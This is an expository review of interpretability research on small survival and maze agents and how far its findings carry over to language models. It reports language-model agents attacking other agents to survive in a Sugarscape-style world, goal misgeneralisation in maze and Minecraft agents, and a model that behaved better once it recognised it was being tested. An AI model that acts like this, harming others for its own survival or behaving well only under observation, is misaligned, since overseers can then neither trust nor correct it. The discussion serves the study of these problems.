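Suppose a forager normally lives 400 steps, lives 100 when its memory units are set to neutral values, and lives 325 when only those units work normally. Necessity is then 0.75 and sufficiency 0.81. But an agent that never eats also lives 100 steps, on the energy it starts with. So without its memory, this forager gained nothing from foraging, and 0.75 was the highest necessity score it could get. Subtracting 100 from each lifespan gives a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.75.

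### Several explanations can pass the same tests

More than one explanation may score well on all three standards. For example, a forager might alternate between two food patches unless a warning light reverses its choice. It goes right if it last ate on the left or the light is on, but not both. Its network might compute whether at least one of these conditions is true and whether both are, then go right if the first check is true and the second is false. It might instead check for "last ate on the left, light off" and "last ate on the right, light on", and go right if either is true. Both designs produce the same action in all four situations.

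In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking inside a network can settle whether an interpretation is right. They used the same logical function, XOR, and trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit. They used two strategies.

1. **Find the circuit first.** They ran each part of the network on its own and kept the parts that still computed XOR without error. There were 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activity, and found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or roughly 45,500 in total.
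2. **Choose the algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each placement by swapping activity between runs and checking that the network's output changed as the algorithm's did. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, and both algorithms had some.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading.

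These totals overstate the disagreement that would matter to someone studying a forager. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they put the same algorithm in different neurons, and some of the circuits may differ only in redundant parts. XOR also has only four input combinations, apart from some added noise, so there are few ways to tell designs apart. When the researchers trained one network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, but it showed no clear further drop beyond four functions. A world with several needs might also allow fewer explanations, but nobody has counted them in a forager. The central finding still holds, because two different algorithms passed a strict swapping test in one network.

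*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports signs of the same problem in larger networks, language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, though nobody can list all their circuits. Yavuz made the question manageable by taking 12 neurons at a time and testing all 4,096 subsets. The models had to answer two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain Scar. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on the first step alone, whose answer is Simba.

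| Model | Riddles where the swap made the model prefer the first-step answer | Smallest subset that did this | Of those riddles, how many had two non-overlapping subsets that each did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Random groups of 12 never changed the preference. A researcher who tested only the full group could have concluded that those 12 neurons together hold the answer, but a few of them were usually enough, and two separate sets often worked equally well. Alternative sets were more common when the model's preference was weaker. Of the riddles below a certain margin, 13 of 15 had them, compared with 4 of 13 above it. Yavuz chose that margin after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test. If it holds, researchers would be less likely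 to find a single part that decides a forager's route when the forager only slightly prefers one path to another.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which interpretation is right. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra neuron should count against an explanation that also differs in other ways.

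### Comparing two networks without explaining either

Sun and Toneva ask an easier question, which is whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it may be. Their method starts by making variants of each network, altering only parts that don't affect the task. It then checks whether a network's activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other network, where "closer" means that a linear transformation can convert one into the other with less error. If q is the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer, the score is

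congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|.

If the two networks work the same way, each is closer about half the time, so q is 0.5 and the score is 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, q is 1 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how similar two algorithms were.

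They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on working out who receives an object in a sentence. Earlier studies had found that each family uses its own circuit for this task across model sizes. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

For foragers, this could turn the last step of the procedure into a measurement. Researchers could score every pair of trained agents and see whether they form one group or several before explaining any of them. But to use the method, researchers have to know which parts don't matter, and more than one circuit can explain the same behavior. A high score also shows only that two agents work alike, so a mistaken interpretation of one would carry over to the other.

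### When non-uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues also set out a reply to their own result. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is adequate if it lets people predict or control the system, even if many others work equally well. There is a precedent in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe motion in terms of different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

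The precedent applies only to explanations that make the same predictions in every situation, and explanations of an agent often agree only on the tests run so far. For example, a forager that returns to food it can no longer see may have stored either the food's location or a list of turns. Either explanation is enough to predict that it returns, but predicting what it does after a rock falls on the path requires knowing which one is right.

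The reply is therefore sound if the researcher says in advance which predictions the interpretation has to support. Researchers can then ignore rival interpretations that agree on all of those predictions, but must test the ones that don't. People usually want an interpretation for situations nobody has tried, which is also a reason to prefer explanations that name a mechanism over summaries of behaviour.

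### Forecasts made before the maze results

One team invited the public to predict its findings. TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, described the cheese-seeking maze network and its training, promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive, and asked readers to post forecasts first. The questions covered:

- where the agent would go when the cheese lay outside its usual region, and which features of the maze would decide this
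- whether the team could make the agent ignore cheese, or send it to chosen squares, by editing its activity
- whether a linear probe halfway through the network could locate the cheese
- whether the network had a single objective that it planned over, several goals active in different situations, or something stranger
- how often its moves would agree with its own estimates of value.

Only a few of the forecasts can be scored, because there is no complete set of answers. Mini and colleagues later said that they had not answered every question, and had included some to hide what they had found. The team did conclude that the network had several goals, and three readers had given a probability for each of the three options. The Brier score in the next table adds up the squared errors in a reader's probabilities, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

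| Forecast | Single objective | Several goals | Something stranger | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.26 |
| Reader 2 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 1.14 |
| Reader 3 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.37 |
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |

Only one of the three did better than assigning every option the same probability. But the team was grading answers to its own question, and the options were loosely defined. Another reader assigned 0.5% to a single objective and 99% to something stranger, and wrote that the probability of several goals depended on the definition.

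An appendix included a question about which distances would affect the agent's choice between the cheese and the top-right corner, with the other distances held constant. One reader answered it, and that answer can be partly checked against a later analysis by Peli Grietzer, a member of the team.

| Closeness that should make the agent take the cheese | Reader's forecast | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
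| Cheese to the fork, in steps | 73% | Strong support |
| Cheese to the corner, in a straight line | 90% | Strong support |
| Cheese to the fork, in a straight line | 70% | Weak support; dropping it made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 runs |
| Cheese to the corner, in steps | 92% | Effect reversed once the other distances were included |
| Fork to the corner, in a straight line | 35% | No better than guessing when used alone |

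The reader's most confident forecast was wrong. Each distance involving the cheese, taken alone, helped to predict the agent's choice, so the reader had judged the correlations well. But the reader misjudged which of them would remain after controlling for the others, as people who interpret networks also do.

It remained unclear whether the agent could be sent to chosen squares. Readers put the chance that this would be impossible in three quarters of mazes at 7%, 15%, 20% and 75%. Mini and colleagues later roughly estimated that, in the largest mazes, editing about 11 of 32,768 numbers would work about 50% of the time for the top left corner and 14% for the bottom right. That suggests the reader who said 75% had reason to be sceptical, but the estimate covers only two difficult corners.

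Exercises like this guard against the feeling that one knew it all along by measuring how surprising a result is, but they don't measure whether the interpretation is right. The forecasters were also few and self-selected, and one had already discussed the results with the team. A commenter suggested that forecasters write what they expect if a given assumption holds and what they expect if it doesn't, so that a wrong forecast counts against something specific.

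*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a measure, explanation utility, that would test the interpretation itself. It is the chance that people predict the system correctly with the explanation, minus their chance without it. The maze exercise measured only the second of these. To measure the first, the team could have given some readers its explanation and others only recordings of the agent, then asked both groups to predict what the agent would do in new mazes and after new edits. If 78% of the first group's predictions and 60% of the second's were correct, the explanation utility would be 18 percentage points.

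### A scoring sheet and one example

Suppose researchers train five foraging agents from different seeds in a 20×20 world where each agent sees 5×5 cells and food grows back. Their short claim is "this agent stores the location of the last food patch". Their full claim is that for at least 50 steps after the patch goes out of view, the recurrent state holds the patch's location relative to the agent, in a form a linear probe can read, and that the agent uses this information to return to the patch. Each line of the sheet scores 2 for a pass, 1 for a partial pass and 0 for a failure. All the results are invented, and lines 3 to 8 concern the first agent.

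| Line | Pass mark, set in advance | Invented result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Could fail | Names a result that would refute it | A swap with no effect would refute it | 2 |
| 2. Predictions first | Predictions and analysis fixed before testing | Both fixed | 2 |
| 3. Simple rivals | Probe error at most half that of a baseline given the view, true position and last ten moves | 1.6 cells, compared with 4.8 | 2 |
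| 4. Unseen worlds | Error of at most 2 cells on new maps, including 40×40 ones | 1.7 cells on 20×20 maps, 5.2 on 40×40 maps | 1 |
| 5. Faithfulness | After a swap with another life, goes to that life's patch in at least 60% of trials | 148 of 200 (74%), compared with 10 of 200 (5%) after a swap between lives with the same last patch | 2 |
| 6. Completeness | Predicts at least 80% of moves made with no food in view | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 1 |
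| 7. Simplicity | One stored location and one rule | As claimed | 2 |
| 8. Other mechanisms | Rules out a list of turns, the nearest patch and a fixed map | Rules out the first two | 1 |
| 9. Seeds | All five agents pass line 5 | Four pass with 70% to 80%; the fifth scores 7% | 1 |

The total is 14 out of 18, but a 0 on line 3 or line 5 should be enough to reject this claim whatever the other scores, because the agent would then either add nothing to the baseline's information or make no use of what it stores. A score of 1 should change the wording of the claim. The pass marks are matters of judgement, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* says of the thresholds in its own scheme, so the researchers should set them before seeing the results.

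The claim in line 8 is that the agent stores only the last patch's location relative to itself. The agent got around a new wall in 132 of 200 trials, which it could not have done by following a stored list of turns. When the last patch was not the nearest one, a probe located the last patch to within 1.8 cells and the nearest only to within 4.1. But the agent might store both the patch's position and its own on a fixed map, and subtract one from the other. A linear probe can do the same subtraction, and swapping the whole recurrent state moves both positions together, so neither test can distinguish the two designs. Changing only the agent's stored position might distinguish them, if the researchers can find where it is stored. An agent with a fixed map should then set off in the wrong direction, while an agent that stores only the relative location should be unaffected.

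The researchers can therefore claim that in four of five training runs, on maps up to 20 cells wide, the recurrent state held the location of the last food patch and the agent used it to return there. They should drop the phrase "relative to the agent". They also can't say that most such agents work this way, because four out of five is compatible with a true share from about 28% to 99%. If the fifth agent survives as long as the others, it has another way of finding food, and the researchers should examine it next.

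## What results from a small world say about larger systems

A well-tested interpretation of a forager covers only the networks and maps on which researchers tested it. In the invented scoring example, the probe's error tripled when the maps grew from 20 to 40 cells wide. Besides the difference in the size of its world, a language model has a different architecture from a forager, learned from text, and can have thousands of times as many weights. Anyone who studies small agents to understand large systems therefore needs an argument for why the results should carry over.

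### The case for transfer

The clearest version of the argument concerns programs that people can read, and it runs as follows.

1. Researchers write an algorithm that learns a predictive model of its surroundings, and another that uses this model to choose actions. They know both line by line.
2. The learned model divides the world roughly as people do, for example with one part for chairs and another for tables, so people can inspect it.
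3. In a toy world, the learned model is small enough for a person to understand completely. A model of the real world would be far too big.
4. The same code runs in both worlds, and only the contents of the model grow.
5. Someone who understands why the code behaves well in the toy world therefore also knows how it will behave in the large one.

Sorting a list shows how a result from a small case can apply to larger ones. Insertion sort takes one item at a time and puts it in its place among those already sorted. If you step through it on the list 3, 1, 2, you can see why the sorted part stays sorted after every insertion. The reason doesn't depend on the length of the list, so it holds for three million items as well as for three. If you only ran the program on a thousand short lists and found no mistakes, you would have much less reason to trust it on long ones, because you wouldn't know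 why it works.

The same approach could help researchers build an agent that doesn't plan far ahead. In a transparent planner, they could find the line where the program feeds its predictions back into its model, and limit how many times it does so. For example, if a forager's model predicts one step at a time, stopping it after three predictions would keep the forager from looking more than three steps ahead.

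The limit of three predictions holds in any world, but its effect may change. A larger system might learn to predict the result of "walk to the lake" in a single prediction, and three such predictions could cover hundreds of steps. The agent would then no longer be short-sighted, even though the code worked exactly as expected. Step 5 is therefore safe only for properties that depend on the code alone, and many important properties also depend on what the system has learned.

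The more basic problem is that trained networks don't satisfy step 1. Researchers know the code that trained a forager, but the algorithm that chooses its moves is in the weights. Training on a different task produces a different algorithm, so a forager and a language model don't run the same program on inputs of different sizes. The argument would still apply if interpretability tools made networks transparent, but researchers can't assume they already have those tools, because they hope to use small worlds to develop them.

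The closest match among trained networks is the Sokoban planner, which Taufeeque and colleagues understood well enough to repair when it failed on larger boards. But running the same network on larger boards is a much smaller step than moving from that network to a language model.

### Two objections

Even if the program is transparent, intuitions that people form on weak systems may fail for far more capable ones. Longer lists don't pose new kinds of problem for a sorting program, but a more capable agent may do things that no weak agent can, such as working out that someone is testing it. People who raise this objection still accept toy results as one source of evidence. Supporters of the argument reply that researchers would use their intuitions to design experiments and build formal models, and would check these again as the system grew. This plan is reasonable as long as the checks reveal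 a new problem before it causes serious harm.

Critics also complain that experiments in simple gridworlds rarely produce surprising results. If the desired behaviour is "reach the goal without disabling the off switch", you can usually work out what will happen without running the experiment. Defenders answer that nobody should trust a solution that fails in a gridworld. Critics respond that a good solution to an alignment problem might need a rich world model and detailed communication with people, including feedback, which gridworlds lack.

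The complaint about surprise is stronger for behaviour than for internal design. Two of the three readers who forecast what kind of goals the maze network had did worse than they would have by giving every option the same probability. Few people would have guessed that the Sokoban network tends to select whichever plan connects first. Researchers can therefore still learn about networks from small worlds, even when the agent's behaviour is easy to predict, but what they learn is not necessarily useful elsewhere. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, rather than study only toy problems and hope that someone else will apply the methods to something more important.

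### What can carry over

Whether a result transfers depends on what kind of result it is.

| Result in a small agent | Example | What it offers someone studying a larger system |
|---|---|---|
| A method works or fails | Reading a position with a linear probe | A reason to try the method, or a strong reason to doubt it |
| A mechanism | Adding numbers by rotating points on a circle | A specific thing to look for |
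| A proof that something is possible | Planning in a network with no built-in planner | A reason to stop assuming it can't happen |
| A failure | A probe that reads a signal the agent ignores | A mistake to rule out |

**Methods.** As with planted designs, failure on a small agent counts against a method more than success counts for it. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of new methods work on large models. Suppose also that 95% of those methods work on a small agent, as do 70% of the methods that fail on large models. Success on the small agent then raises the chance that a method works on large models from 20% to only 25%, while failure lowers it to 4%. A similar imbalance will occur whenever small agents are easy enough for most methods to succeed.

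Some methods require abilities that a small agent lacks, so the agent can't provide evidence against them. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research that trains language models to report their own hidden objectives, but a forager can't report anything.

**Mechanisms.** *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a transformer with a single layer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°, so the answer is 2. The network performs this calculation with formulas such as

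cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports a counterpart in language models. Such a counterpart is much easier to find if a researcher already knows the small version, but the evidence for it still has to come from the larger model.

Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), they can explain how small models learn from examples in their prompts. But the claim that they account for most such learning in large models is still a hypothesis.

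The explanation of the small network may also be wrong. Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks called group operations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces researchers' attempts to explain the networks that learn them. A 2023 paper proposed one algorithm, a 2024 paper argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 paper found gaps in both. Anyone who had searched a large model for the 2023 algorithm could have missed what the model was doing.

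One convincing example is enough to show that something can happen. The Sokoban planner shows that ordinary training can produce planning, but not how often it does so. The theorem that general agents contain world models applies more fully to larger systems, because it covers agents of any size that meet its conditions.

A failure in a small agent gives researchers a specific mistake to check for in a larger one. For instance, the maze network sometimes ignored the cheese and went to the corner where the cheese had always been in training. A Minecraft agent with about 70 times as many parameters made a related mistake.

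### Familiar methods in a larger survival world

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, studied VPT, a 250-million-parameter network that plays the survival game Minecraft from screen images. It learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded progress towards a diamond pickaxe. When the agent succeeds, it takes 3 to 10 minutes to make the pickaxe, but its direct memory covers only the last 128 frames, or about six seconds.

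Jucys and colleagues got a clear result from their crudest intervention. When they reset the agent's memory at every step, it could barely chop a single log and never crafted anything. More precise interventions were less informative. Using a 15-second recording, they set each of 8,192 numbers in the network's attention layers to zero, one at a time. This affected the agent's actions only when it was already uncertain, and had no effect when its probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%.

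Repeating an experiment was also much harder than in a gridworld. The agent chooses its actions partly at random, so identical starting points lead to different episodes. The researchers once saw it pick up the logs it needed for crafting, drop them and go off to find more trees. They needed over 500 more episodes to see this again, which would take over 125 hours of processor time at their estimate of 15 minutes per run. Hayes, by comparison, could base an analysis on 1.8 million episodes in a 7×7 grid.

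Jucys and colleagues found a mistake resembling the maze network's when they changed the Minecraft agent's world. They made a villager in brown clothes stand still under some tree leaves. In about 30% of episodes the agent punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in an unfamiliar situation. That description fits the maze network better, because the Minecraft agent may have had the intended goal of collecting wood and misidentified what it saw.

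The distinction affects which fix would work. A better vision system might save the villager, but it wouldn't stop the maze network from going to the corner. The researchers tried a cruder solution and blocked any attack unless the agent was at least 99% certain. The agent then left the villager alone, but later got stuck while trying to dig through grass. They also acknowledge studying only one trained network, so another training run might not produce the same mistake.

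### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses a gridworld to test a larger system, GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with about 20 billion parameters and openly available weights. The model reads a text version of the grid, writes out its reasoning, and chooses one move towards a goal. It has no energy level and can't die.

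The researchers used grids from 7×7 to 15×15, with six densities of walls ranging from open space to a maze. They generated ten grids for each combination of size and density, and ran the agent ten times on each grid. A run ended if the agent took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path.

The agent could always see the whole grid, so the task did not require it to remember anything about the world. The researchers had also tried hiding cells until the agent came near them, but GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps unnecessarily and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also made the last two mistakes. The researchers therefore left partial observability for later work, which was sensible because they could not have distinguished a lack of goals from a lack of skill. As a result, the study provides little evidence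 about the kind of memory that survival gridworlds usually test.

#### Behaviour and useless keys

The agent's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open space to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The agent therefore doesn't seem to rely on a habit such as always heading right.

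The next test added keys. In some grids the agent needed a key to open a door, while in others the key had no use.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs in which the agent took the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| A key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | – |

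The agent handled the necessary key well, but it also tended to move toward useless keys. In the grids with a key and no door, 75% of its mistaken moves brought it closer to the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, which competes with the goal in the prompt.

The agent does seem to be drawn to keys, but it is uncertain how much this lowers its success rate, if at all. The success rates on the two-route grids differ by only about four runs in a hundred, which could easily be chance. It would also help to know how often the agent took the same route with the key removed, because it might already have preferred that side.

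#### A decoded map

To look for a map inside the model, the researchers recorded its activity just before it began to reason. They trained a small neural network to predict what was in a cell from this activity and the cell's coordinates. They repeated this for every cell to produce a complete map.

This nonlinear probe classified roughly 70% of cells correctly, with a best score of 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe scored 39.1% on those grids. The decoded maps usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they often marked neighbouring cells as well and missed many walls. The best single guess for either position was less than two cells from the true one on average, even on 15×15 grids.

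The prompt contains the whole grid, so a baseline that reads the prompt would be perfect. The maps therefore show that the model has gathered some of the layout into its activity at the end of the prompt, but they can't show memory. Some of the accuracy may not depend on the model's activity. The outer ring of the example grids consists of walls, and on an 11×11 grid it makes up 40 of the 121 cells. A probe could learn to label many of these cells from their coordinates alone, so the same probe without the model's activity would be a useful control.

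The researchers then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded one. They concluded that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% on the real one, so the real grid predicted the agent's moves better than the map that supposedly guided them. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal. A fairer comparison would use maps with random errors of the same size. If those maps also accounted for about 58% of the mistakes, decoding the agent's map would not have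 helped explain them.

#### Plans before and after reasoning

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so it could not use its early predictions to work out later ones.

| What the probe got exactly right | Activity before reasoning | Activity after reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The first five moves | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

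The map's accuracy changed in the opposite direction, falling from about 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. The researchers infer that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the general layout and a longer plan towards the next action.

The improvement for the first move is unsurprising, because the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning. The evidence for a longer plan depends on a baseline that is too easy to beat. People and agents crossing a grid often keep going in the same direction. If each move has a 70% chance of repeating the one before, a probe that identifies the first move 41.5% of the time and then predicts four repeats will get all five right about 10% of the time. It would beat the reported score without any information about a longer plan.

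The researchers' main way of checking whether the probe was solving the maze by itself was to vary its size. Larger probes did not consistently perform better, and the researchers take this as evidence that the plan comes from the model. But a larger probe may also do worse because it overfits the 3,000 training examples.

#### Changing the model's activity

Interventions could have settled some of these questions. The researchers made pairs of 7×7 grids with the agent or the goal in different positions, so that the best move differed. They then copied the model's activity on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once always changed it, except in the 144 control cases where both grids had the same best move, and there it never did.

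The success of replacing every layer is weak evidence about how the model stores a map, because replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is almost the same as giving it a different grid to read. The failure of replacing single layers doesn't prove that the decoded information is useless, because other layers still carried the original grid and the model could have used those. Similarly, a corridor agent with two copies of its direction keeps going when a researcher erases one.

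The claims about the agent's skill and its attraction to keys rest on behaviour, while those about its map, its plan and the effect of reasoning rest on probes alone. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established the causal link, but in the Sokoban agent, adding a probe's direction made the agent take a different route. In this study, a probing method carried over from small agents to a language model, but without the causal evidence that made the Sokoban result convincing.

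### A method that broke on a smaller board

Factors other than a system's size can also prevent transfer. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a researcher's account of an unfinished project, describes an attempt to extend the Sokoban probes to pairs of agents. Two agents start in a shared area of a 9×7 grid and go through one of three corridors to separate goals. Neither can see the other's goal, and both lose reward if they collide.

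A linear probe was trained to predict, from one agent's internal activity, which corridor its partner would choose. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.344 at the start, about the same as guessing, and 0.903 after five steps. The agent seemed to infer its partner's intention by watching it move.

This conclusion needs an observation baseline, because after five steps the partner may already be in a corridor or next to one. The author also points out that both agents used the same network, so what looks like one agent's knowledge of the other might come from their shared weights.

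Even in this small grid, adding the probe's direction for a corridor failed to change the agent's route, though it slightly changed the probabilities of its next action. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random direction. The author suspects that the network stores the partner's intention across many weak signals, and that its policy doesn't use the direction the probe found.

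The next experiments used Overcooked, a game in which two agents put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. The available agents compressed the board into 64 numbers before their recurrent layer, so no part of their memory corresponded to a particular square. Adding a direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but it was unclear whether the agent now believed there was a dish somewhere, wanted one, or was confused.

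The method failed on Overcooked even though the 5×5 board had fewer than half as many cells as the grid where the probe worked. It failed because the new network had a flat recurrent state, without the spatial layout the method relied on. The ForageWorld agents also had a flat recurrent state, yet probes could read their position from it. The author's conclusion that, with current techniques, interpreting agents in spatial worlds requires a memory that matches the grid cell by cell is therefore too strong. But a flat state does rule out the simple procedure of reading and editing one square at a time, which the best Sokoban experiments depended on.

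### Survival behaviour in language models

Other researchers have put language models into survival worlds and studied only their behaviour. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used a 30×30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents that compete for resources. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and a food source gives 50. An agent dies when its energy runs out. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

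The researchers explained these rules in the prompt but did not tell the agents to survive. In one experiment, two agents with 20 units each stood next to each other in a world without food. The researchers repeated it with an added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In another, they told agents to collect treasure beyond a poison zone and warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill them.

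| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed the instruction despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

When there was a safe path to the treasure, every model except GPT-4o-mini always obeyed. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that language models pick up survival-oriented habits from training on human text, and they describe the attacks as evidence that some models have genuine survival instincts.

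A single survival instinct doesn't explain the results very well. A model with a strong drive to survive should attack when starving and stay out of the poison. GPT-4o did both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and always obeyed the instruction to cross the poison. Three models that never attacked usually refused to cross. Larger models were not consistently more aggressive either, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

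An agent may refuse to cross the poison for reasons other than a wish to live. If it expects to die on the way, it could refuse because it doesn't expect to reach the treasure. It might also be imitating sensible characters in its training text, who usually avoid poison.

The effect of the game sentence is similarly ambiguous. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that its original aggression was a real survival response, but it could equally mean that the drive was not very deep, since one added sentence mostly removed it. The percentages are all consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o attacked five times without the sentence and once with it. With that few trials, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time.

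Agents sometimes wrote that they needed to attack to survive. These statements are still only behavioural evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced its action. The study did not examine the models' internal activity, which it leaves to future work. Its evidence is therefore about what these models do in a survival world, and can't show whether any of them has a survival goal.

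In the study, language models collected two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed the coordinates of nearby objects as when it showed them on a text map. Researchers who give a model a text map may therefore mistake difficulty in reading the map for poor planning.

### Where interpretability of large models stands

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers can extract recognisable features from models with billions of parameters, trace some of the circuits behind particular tasks, and change some behaviours by editing internal activity. But these methods explain only a fraction of what a model does. The review gives the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, although there could be one in the other 70%.

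In a small world, researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by examining everything. Taufeeque and colleagues could inspect all 96 channels of the Sokoban network, but doing the same for the largest language models isn't feasible. One alternative is to train a simplified copy of a model whose computations are easier to trace. The review reports that training one kind of copy can already take thousands of GPU hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. Probes need much less compute but give a coarser picture. A simplified copy may also produce the same outputs as the original through different computations, so finding no deception in the copy doesn't show that the original has none.

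Architecture causes further difficulties. Many recent language models, including GPT-OSS-20B, are mixtures of experts, which send each input through only a few of many small subnetworks. Changing the activity at one layer can alter which subnetworks the later layers use, which makes it hard to tell what caused a change in the output. Most current methods were designed for transformers, while many of the foragers in this literature are recurrent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that some transformer methods have worked on newer recurrent language models, with varying success. How those models store and update information in their recurrent state is still an open question, and small foragers are well suited to research on it.

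These limits have led some researchers to change their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, a goal it considers far out of reach. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features. It judged them mostly by how accurately they reconstructed the activity and how few features they needed, and later felt it had learned little from these scores.

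The team learned more from testing a practical prediction. It expected classifiers built on the simpler features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It now recommends choosing a concrete task on which success would be real evidence of progress. The same advice applies to small worlds, where a method can easily score well without helping anyone predict or change what an agent does.

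Not everyone accepts the change of direction. In the discussion of the post, one critic argues that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity and that their uses are almost impossible to foresee. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes researchers who still aim for complete understanding, because a partial account can't rule out a hidden failure. The disagreement is mainly about whether such work can succeed soon enough to help; the DeepMind team doesn't claim that it is useless.

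*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, as its main example of practical success. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda notes that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

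Mini and colleagues had used the same kind of subtraction in 2023 to make the maze network behave as though it could not see the cheese. The method therefore carried over to a much larger system, even though the networks have little else in common. But the problem it helped to solve doesn't arise in a maze or a survival gridworld, where the agent can't recognise that someone is testing it.
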